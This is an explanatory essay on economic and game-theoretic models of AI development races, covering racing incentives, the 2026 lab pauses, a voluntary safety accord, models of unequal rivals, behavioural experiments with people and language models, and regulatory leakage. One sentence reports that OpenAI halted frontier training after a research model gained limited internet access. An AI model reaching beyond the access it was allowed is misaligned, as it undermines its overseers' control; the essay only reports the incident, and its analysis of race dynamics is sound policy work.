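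The share of the danger due to the reward for speed, rather than to labs ignoring the harm they do to others, depends on which problem a government solves first. If it first removes the reward for speed, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring. If it first makes each lab count the full harm from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the reward for speed then adds only 39 percent of the total improvement. The order matters because each problem makes the other worse. A lab that counts a third of the harm behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

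When Gan starts from 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, which is about 7 times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times when Gan starts from 75 percent. The prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average over the two orders, down from 65 percent in the main case.

If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, the labs would race even if arriving first earned them nothing. At 10 percent, for example, a month's delay removes only 0.63 percent of hazard, which is too little for three labs that ignore one another's losses to accept the delay. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are below 12 percent, although they aren't about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. If the risk is that low, policies that reduce the rewards of being first should be less effective.

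The results also depend on delay being useful. If safety knowledge did not build up over time, labs would not delay, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs settle on 50 percent. With the original κ, they would race at 95 percent.

Gan lists several other limits of his model. The labs can't change pace when they fall behind or pull ahead, or choose their own safety effort, and the model doesn't count revenue from customers during the takeoff. His common rule is also the one that suits the labs best. It leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else, which would be a reason to go even more slowly. It also leaves out the benefits customers would get from having better AI sooner.

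### Sharing chips and sharing findings

In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which is divided more ways when there are more developers. Gan reports that they found this division shifts resources towards speed. The two models point the same way despite their different assumptions, which gives more reason to trust the result than either model alone.

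A merger removes the reason to hurry but also makes it possible to go faster. Suppose Gan's three labs merged and pooled their chips. If the merged lab still put half of its compute into capability research, his formula gives a takeoff of about 12.5 months, compared with 18 for three separate labs. In Gan's model the merged lab would slow down, because its hurdle is only r, but a real company that still had a competitor might not.

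Gan also finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would move all the labs forward by the same amount, raising the hazard and bringing forward everyone's earnings in the same proportion. Each lab would then weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience and accept any month of delay with V ≥ r.

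This is surprising, since people usually expect openness to speed things up. It depends on a level of openness that no frontier developer practises. A developer that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race in private. Releasing a model's weights is much less open than this, because the developer can still keep its training methods and unreleased models private. Published findings also help foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

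Gan replaces one representative lab with several identical ones, which have the same chips, the same safety effort and the same interest in the prize. This is enough to show why an industry might race, but it can't show which developer to worry about.

### Slowing down alone

Suppose one of three racing labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set for all three, while the others remain free to choose. The others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Applying the limit to all three labs would lower the probability to 6 percent, so one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction. A milder limit achieves a similar share. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

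Most of the 18-point reduction comes from the lone lab's own systems. If its rivals had carried on as before, removing almost a third of the industry's hazard would still have lowered the probability to about 61 percent. The rivals' response accounts for only about 4 points.

The rivals slow down because each now has one serious competitor instead of two, so a further head start is worth slightly less. But when one of N labs slows a little, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's ordinary business. With two labs, the other always follows. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business. Gan assumes it is worth exactly 3 times, so the others don't react to small changes. With four, the threshold is 8 times, and below it the others would rather speed up.

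The lone lab finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning drops from a third to about 1 percent. Gan's figures and payoff formula imply that its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting the greater chance of survival, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles.

### The pauses of 2026

No frontier developer has tried anything so drastic, but two have held back some of their own work. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI was taking a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

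Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out ideas for legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken by itself. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment.

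Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that delays by a week also gives up more progress than it used to. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay achieves much less. Lifland puts the delay's median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run but not its research, so its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods the next model will use.

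Both may be right, because a company can release a model six weeks late, and perhaps lose customers, while hardly changing when dangerous systems arrive. In Gan's three-lab race, one lab finishing a full six weeks later would lower the 75 percent by about one percentage point, and one finishing two or three days later would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. These figures don't count what Anthropic does with the time, which may well be the main benefit. Better security, for example, would be worth much more than a three-day delay if it stopped a less careful developer from stealing the model.

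Some people doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on their later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the pause as cover for racing. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, which is a weakness of any pause that nobody checks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem worried, but one day's trading less than two weeks after the company went public is poor evidence.

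A second step may matter more. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic, in what it calls an experiment, will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that if such a wait continued throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Longer waits also have a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

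These delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure and that the driver needed to stop. His objection goes further than Gan's because, if he is right, a common rule would also fail unless it stopped development altogether.

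The pauses were too short to be a good test of Gan's prediction about lone restraint. They lasted between eleven days and a few weeks, while the lone lab he describes slows down for years. OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic at the top of Epoch AI's index within seven weeks of its second pause. This suggests that a developer can pause briefly without losing its position, but it is little evidence about long pauses.

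### An accord without a speed limit

The leaders of five frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip company Nvidia met President Trump on 29 September 2026 and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

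Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

Five frontier developers made the same promises on the same day, which goes somewhat further than one company acting alone. But Gan points out that the promises don't change any part of the racing hurdle. Each lab still gains just as much from arriving a month earlier, so in his model none of them slows down.

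The audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. By a rough estimate from Gan's model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That is a large improvement, but the same safety share under a common rule would bring it to 4 percent. Part of the benefit disappears because labs race harder when they do more safety research. A month's delay then removes less hazard at the racing pace, so the labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

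The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive instead. A 25 percent improvement would lower the probability to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. This assumes that labs recalculate their pace after a small fall in risk, which most companies probably don't do. The worry is still reasonable, because an executive whose lab has just passed an audit may feel entitled to go faster.

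The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law with the same terms would make the audits harder to skip but would still let each developer choose its own speed.

### The case for going first

The labs in Gan's model have fixed goals, so they can't persuade one another. One lab can influence another only by changing its chance of winning. The 27 percent is therefore an estimate of what a lone lab achieves if nobody admires it, copies it or is embarrassed by it. People who favour going first think these effects are large.

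Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He also admits that this strategy involves a tension, because a company sets a more powerful example when it is in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

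The recent evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators about two weeks before the accord committed five of its competitors and suppliers to outside audits, and Amodei presents the accord as advocating similar steps. The timing fits his account, but an auditor isn't the same as an evaluator with an employee's access, and the White House may have had its own reasons. But several companies have dropped or weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally. Example seems to work better for practices that slow developers down only a little than for pauses, roughly as Gan's hurdle would predict.

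A developer can also benefit others by delaying slightly, at almost no loss to itself. A lab in Gan's race has already chosen the pace that suits it best, so the losses and gains from one more month almost cancel out. The lab loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff in lost time and lost chances, and gains 2.75 percent in safety. Everyone else gets the added safety without giving anything up. The lab's net loss grows quickly, though, as the delay gets longer.

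One argument against going much further is that the lab might hand the lead to a worse developer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it is in charge, but only 60 percent if a competitor is. On those estimates, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome if the competitor then took the lead. This reasoning holds if the estimates are right, but it depends entirely on the company being safer than its rivals. It doesn't apply among identical labs, and several companies can believe they are the safest at the same time.

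The most practical reason for a company to pause first is to learn how to do it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. A company that pauses finds out which jobs it can stop, how long that takes and what its researchers do in the meantime. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful partly as practice. If governments later impose a common rule, they will need to know whether companies can obey it and how an inspector could check that they do, and a company that has already tried pausing will be able to show them.

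## Races between unequal developers

In Li Gan's race, every lab has the same reason to hurry. When one developer is ahead, the leader may have time to spare for safety, while the follower may be able to win only by being less careful. The danger depends on how far apart they are, how much each would mind losing, and what each knows about the other.

### The gap between first and second

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds transformative AI first. The winner's s is the chance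 of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone.

Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and doesn't care who wins if e is 0.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. Overtaking is better if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't safely go higher than that:

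safety of the winner = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e

With a gap of 0.2 between the leader and the second team and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the gap would cut that chance to 20 percent, because the leader is more cautious when it is further ahead.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

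The model also implies that two exactly level teams would drop safety altogether. That result is too extreme for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which were roughly level in November 2026. The result comes from the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race, whereas in Gan's model a month's head start improves a lab's odds only a little.

Bova and colleagues used the model to study a "windfall clause", an agreement in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the losers also value. Suppose three companies have an enmity of 1 and promise half the prize to causes, and they value money given to those causes 60 percent as much as money they keep. By the paper's formulas, they behave as if their enmity were 0.625. The risk of disaster falls from 75 to 61 percent, and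 each company's expected payoff more than doubles. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain the most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. The clause works only if the winner keeps its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

### A follower that gambles

In that model, the second team never overtakes, because the leader always cuts safety just enough to prevent it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race in which the follower sometimes gambles. Two states learn about a dangerous technology at an unpredictable pace, so the follower may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that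 would hurt both.

A follower that is far behind, or wouldn't mind losing very much, uses a risky version of its AI only if it catches up. With such a follower, a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found. But a hostile follower that is only a little way behind will use a risky version, because it has a chance of winning if it does and little chance otherwise. The risk then falls if it catches up.

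Stafford and colleagues compare a race between unequal developers to a footrace. Runners who are nearly level are unlikely to take an illegal short cut if they might well be caught, and runners who are far behind give up. Runners who are a little way behind are the most tempted to cheat.

A leader therefore can't assume that a bigger lead is always safer. A lead large enough to make a hostile rival give up reduces the risk, but a smaller one may only make the rival desperate. The best open-weight model is a few months behind the best closed models, but Stafford and colleagues' results don't establish how many months count as close. That would depend on how fast the follower can move when it stops being careful.

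In their model, safer technology can also make a disaster more likely. Suppose a system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and neither state is willing to use it. If safety research lowers the chance to 10 percent, one of them may use it, which would raise the overall risk from zero to 10 percent. Further improvements would then reduce the risk, because the system is already in use. Safety improvements start to reduce risk sooner when the states are very hostile, because such states are willing to use more dangerous systems. In Gan's race, labs also sped up when safety research became more productive, but this cancelled only part of the benefit.

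### Would a worse catastrophe slow the race?

Two recent models have opposite results on whether developers would slow down if the possible catastrophe were bad enough, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when a developer waits.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two equally capable players who can each deploy an AI system worth V at a cost of I. The system is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, both players suffer a loss of D. The one that deploys first is the leader, and the other gets a share S of the value if all goes well:

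leader's payoff = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower's payoff = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

Each player wants to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The term (1 − π)·D is in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If I is 1, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing, a player prefers to go first whenever V is above 1.25, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 3.75 when D is 10, or above 26.25 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", where both players race to do something that each expects to be harmful. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger without making either player more cautious.

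This result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment and equally safely, so waiting protects nobody. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back. If a developer's restraint makes its rival wait too, or gives either of them time to make the system safer, D no longer drops out.

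The race gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If D is 5, each player is willing to deploy once V is above 0.625, half the earlier figure. If D is 10, each will deploy a system of almost no value to stop the other from going first.

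*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that restraint reduces the risk. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states, but if it paused, there is no such risk. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if the other races. Racing while the other state pauses improves a state's odds of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would.

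Let C be the harm from a catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1. The paper's formulas give the following outcomes when the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about who would win:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Could go either way | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
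| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

In the column headed "Could go either way", each state does what it expects the other to do, so whether they pause or race depends on trust. Unlike in Tan's model, a bad enough catastrophe makes both states pause.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that the temptation to race is greatest when one state is slightly ahead, although they write that it is greatest when the states are evenly matched. With an advantage of 0.1, both states race at values of C where two equal states could have agreed to pause. The follower has less to fear from racing, because its own carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, and it usually doesn't. The leader knows this and races too. This fits Stafford and colleagues' finding about hostile followers, although the two models work quite differently.

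Pausing alone is sometimes viable for a leader with an advantage of 0.2. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader still wins 62 percent of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent instead of 15 percent.

A smaller reward for winning makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, two equal states could agree to pause once C is above 0.8, down from 1.6. Uncertainty about who would win also helps, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds less.

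The answer probably lies between the two models. Tan leaves out the possibility that a rival responds to restraint, but Roussel and colleagues may understate how much a developer gives up by holding back, because one that actually stopped for years would have little chance of winning. Both models treat the race as a single decision, whereas developers can change their pace as they learn what others are doing.

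### A leader that waits

Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their pace at any time, choosing any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. As before, the hazard begins only when the more capable firm passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fraction g of that maximum speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

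In an illustration with α = 20 percent a year, β = 10 percent and g = 0.5, two level firms that race see their profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If they both keep pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow by about 5 percent. Racing therefore gives each an extra 5 percentage points of growth but exposes both to the hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

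- If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, joint pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing.
- If it is between 5 and 10 percent, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If it is above 10 percent, pacing can last but a permanent race cannot, because a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival never did.

The general formulas for the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The second is higher because a leader gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When it slows down alone, it loses growth of its own, and its rival's growth still reduces its profits.

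When one firm is ahead and pacing can last, the leader may slow down while the follower keeps racing. If the leader is at the threshold, its capability rises only as fast as the threshold. If it is above the threshold, it may stop completely. When the follower catches up, both firms pace together. The follower's racing does no harm in this model because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, which has slowed or stopped.

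In the middle range, slowing down makes sense for the leader only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down and is then drawn into a race gets 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make it race. A leader that is already too far above the threshold will also keep racing, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

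Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the illustration, the boundaries fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent, because firms that keep pace with safety can move faster. Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can increase risk, but they studied research that makes a given system less dangerous, which gives states a reason to use it sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead reduces what firms lose by waiting. Safety research could have both effects, so its overall effect on a race is hard to predict.

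The boundaries also rise in proportion to how quickly profits respond to progress. If both effects on profits were ten times as strong, joint pacing would need a hazard of at least 0.5 a year, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. AI companies' sales have recently grown very fast, so the companies might need an extremely strong shared fear of disaster to hold back without help from governments.

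The two firms in the model differ only in which one is ahead. They face the same threshold and earn profits in the same way, so they become identical when the follower catches up. A real follower might care less about a disaster, or be more confident of avoiding one, and keep racing after it catches up. The leader would then have given up its advantage for a short period of safety.

### What rivals know about each other

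Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses the same safety of μ/(n·e), or full safety if that is above 1. With μ = 1, the average risk of disaster compares as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
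| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Teams that know nothing about their positions in a race have to choose a level of safety that suits the average race. Teams that know their positions cut safety sharply when the race is close. They are safer in lopsided races, but not by enough to make up for this, partly because a leader that is already fully safe can't become any safer as its lead grows.

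The size of this effect depends on how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. In its model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the most decisive kind of race, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

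Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on overall safety. Many race models count only the winner's safety, so they leave out disasters the loser causes during or after the race.

Information can also help sustain joint pacing when developers can respond to it. In part of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. A longer lag makes this more tempting. Joint pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is too low, and survives any lag if the hazard is high enough. In the middle range, it lasts only if the lag is short enough.

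The paper's formula gives an idea of how short the lag must be. With the profit figures from the earlier illustration and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, joint pacing survives a lag of up to about eight years if the hazard is 8 percent a year, but only about one year if the hazard is 5.5 percent. If all these rates were ten times as high, as they might be when AI is advancing very fast, the limits would fall to about ten months and five weeks. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so secrecy alone could break an agreement they would otherwise keep.

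Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models, as Anthropic has promised to do. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge can be dangerous, because that finding comes from a one-off race, where teams can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing race, a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond, so the rival has less to gain by speeding up. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if developers already have an understanding about pace, or hope to reach one. Otherwise, close rivals could use it to learn how close they are.

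### People in a race

All these models assume that developers work out the best choice and then make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

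The more often a player chose Unsafe, the greater the risk of losing everything after a win or tie. For a player who chose Unsafe every time, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved the risk. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points earned along the way.

Over nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. Mutual caution was therefore clearly better for both players in the two riskier versions. But players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once in every version, because doing so against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 7 or 10 percent chance of losing it.

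Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how often those players chose Unsafe. In the main analysis of 338 people, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their willingness to take risks made no clear difference. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

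They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In one of the main regressions, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The result was weaker in the type of regression they had originally planned, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

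The effect of falling behind is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. Of the four main regressions that included players' positions, only one found a statistically significant effect, and barely (p = 0.048). That effect applied to players after a round in which both had chosen Safe. In the two simpler regressions the direction was reversed, and players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly. Position is hard to separate from habit in this game, because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

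Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions don't show that one move caused the next. The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, and very little to the idea that followers are more reckless than leaders. The risk in the game was also private, so a careless winner did no harm to the loser. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people behave when a catastrophe would ruin both sides.

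### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. They compared the first five rounds of 420 plays by seven models with those of 340 people from the original experiment. The models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

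A computer program then grouped similar sequences of moves, without data on who had made them, and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but most of the models used only a few. Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two patterns, both beginning with a Safe move by each player. Three mostly cautious patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's plays, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's plays fitted none of the eleven.

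GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. But the rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did next and one of the weakest predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did. Like a representative agent, the model matched the group's average but did not respond as the group did.

Position also affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When instructed to enjoy taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last, perhaps because the boldest players had already moved into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of position, unless its instructions gave it a different attitude to risk.

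Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. This model, which was not one of the seven, recalled the rules almost perfectly but was right only 22 percent of the time when it had to update the state of the race after a move. The stronger models may do much better. Even so, a researcher who used language models to stand in for developers would probably get too little variety and results that depended heavily on which model they chose.

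### When variety helps

The differences between developers discussed so far mostly make races more dangerous or harder to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found a kind of difference that can make races safer. They simulated large populations in which each player follows an always-safe or always-unsafe strategy, races against its neighbours, and tends to copy the strategies of neighbours who do better. Unsafe players develop s times as fast, but each has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

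When the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones if s(1 − p) is above 1. If s is 1.5, speed is therefore worth the risk for everyone when p is below 0.33. But an unsafe player also beats safe rivals to the prize, so in a population where everyone is equally connected, unsafe play spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

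Placing the players on a grid, where each competes with only four or eight neighbours, made almost no difference. When a few players had many connections and most had only a few, unsafe play became less common in the problem region, although it did not disappear. A well-connected safe player keeps earning well when its neighbours copy it, because it then has many safe opponents, whereas a well-connected unsafe player gradually surrounds itself with unsafe opponents and does worse.

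Well-connected players can also be useful targets for a regulator. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of the most connected players permanently safe, unsafe play fell sharply across the whole population. In a much longer race, where winning the final prize hardly matters, making one player in a thousand permanently safe was usually enough. Such interventions could do harm, because in long races with a low risk of disaster the players would have been better off going faster.

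The benefit depends on well-connected players earning more by taking part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of connections, the results were again almost the same as for equally connected players. The players also differ in whom they compete with, not in how capable or careful they are. There are few leading AI developers, and most compete directly with one another. They therefore probably resemble the equally connected population, in which unsafe play takes over, more than the one with a few hubs.

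## Rules that bind only some developers

The regulator in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations could make any player permanently safe. A real government can bind only the developers within reach of its laws, and the others may then do more of whatever the laws restrict. Economists call this leakage. Suppose a rule reduces the risk from the developers it binds by 10 units, but the risk from the others rises by 4 units. Total risk falls by 6 units, and leakage is 40 percent. If leakage is above 100 percent, the rule increases total risk.

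A single-developer model cannot represent leakage, because it includes no developers outside the rule. In Kupiec and Sharpe's work, a representative-investor model failed in much the same way once a margin requirement constrained only some investors.

### Carbon and computing

The measure comes from climate policy. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. Strict rules can raise costs at home, so factories move abroad. The rules can also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes fuel cheaper for other countries.

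*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 25 modelling studies, which found leakage rates from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27. The rate can be negative because clean technology developed under a strict rule can spread to countries without one. Each extra 10 percentage points of global emissions covered by a scheme reduced leakage by nearly 5 points. In one study's model, leakage through trade and relocation fell from 28 to 3 percent when China joined the European Union's efforts.

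Estimates from actual trade tend to be lower. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covered manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found a median leakage rate of about 3 percent and an average of 14 percent. Small open economies had much higher rates. So carbon leakage has usually reduced a rule's benefit without cancelling it.

Writers on AI have begun to apply the idea. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "leakage" for computing work that moves to places with lower taxes on data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that if only one country supervises the companies that rent out computing power, their riskiest customers will go wherever supervision is weakest.

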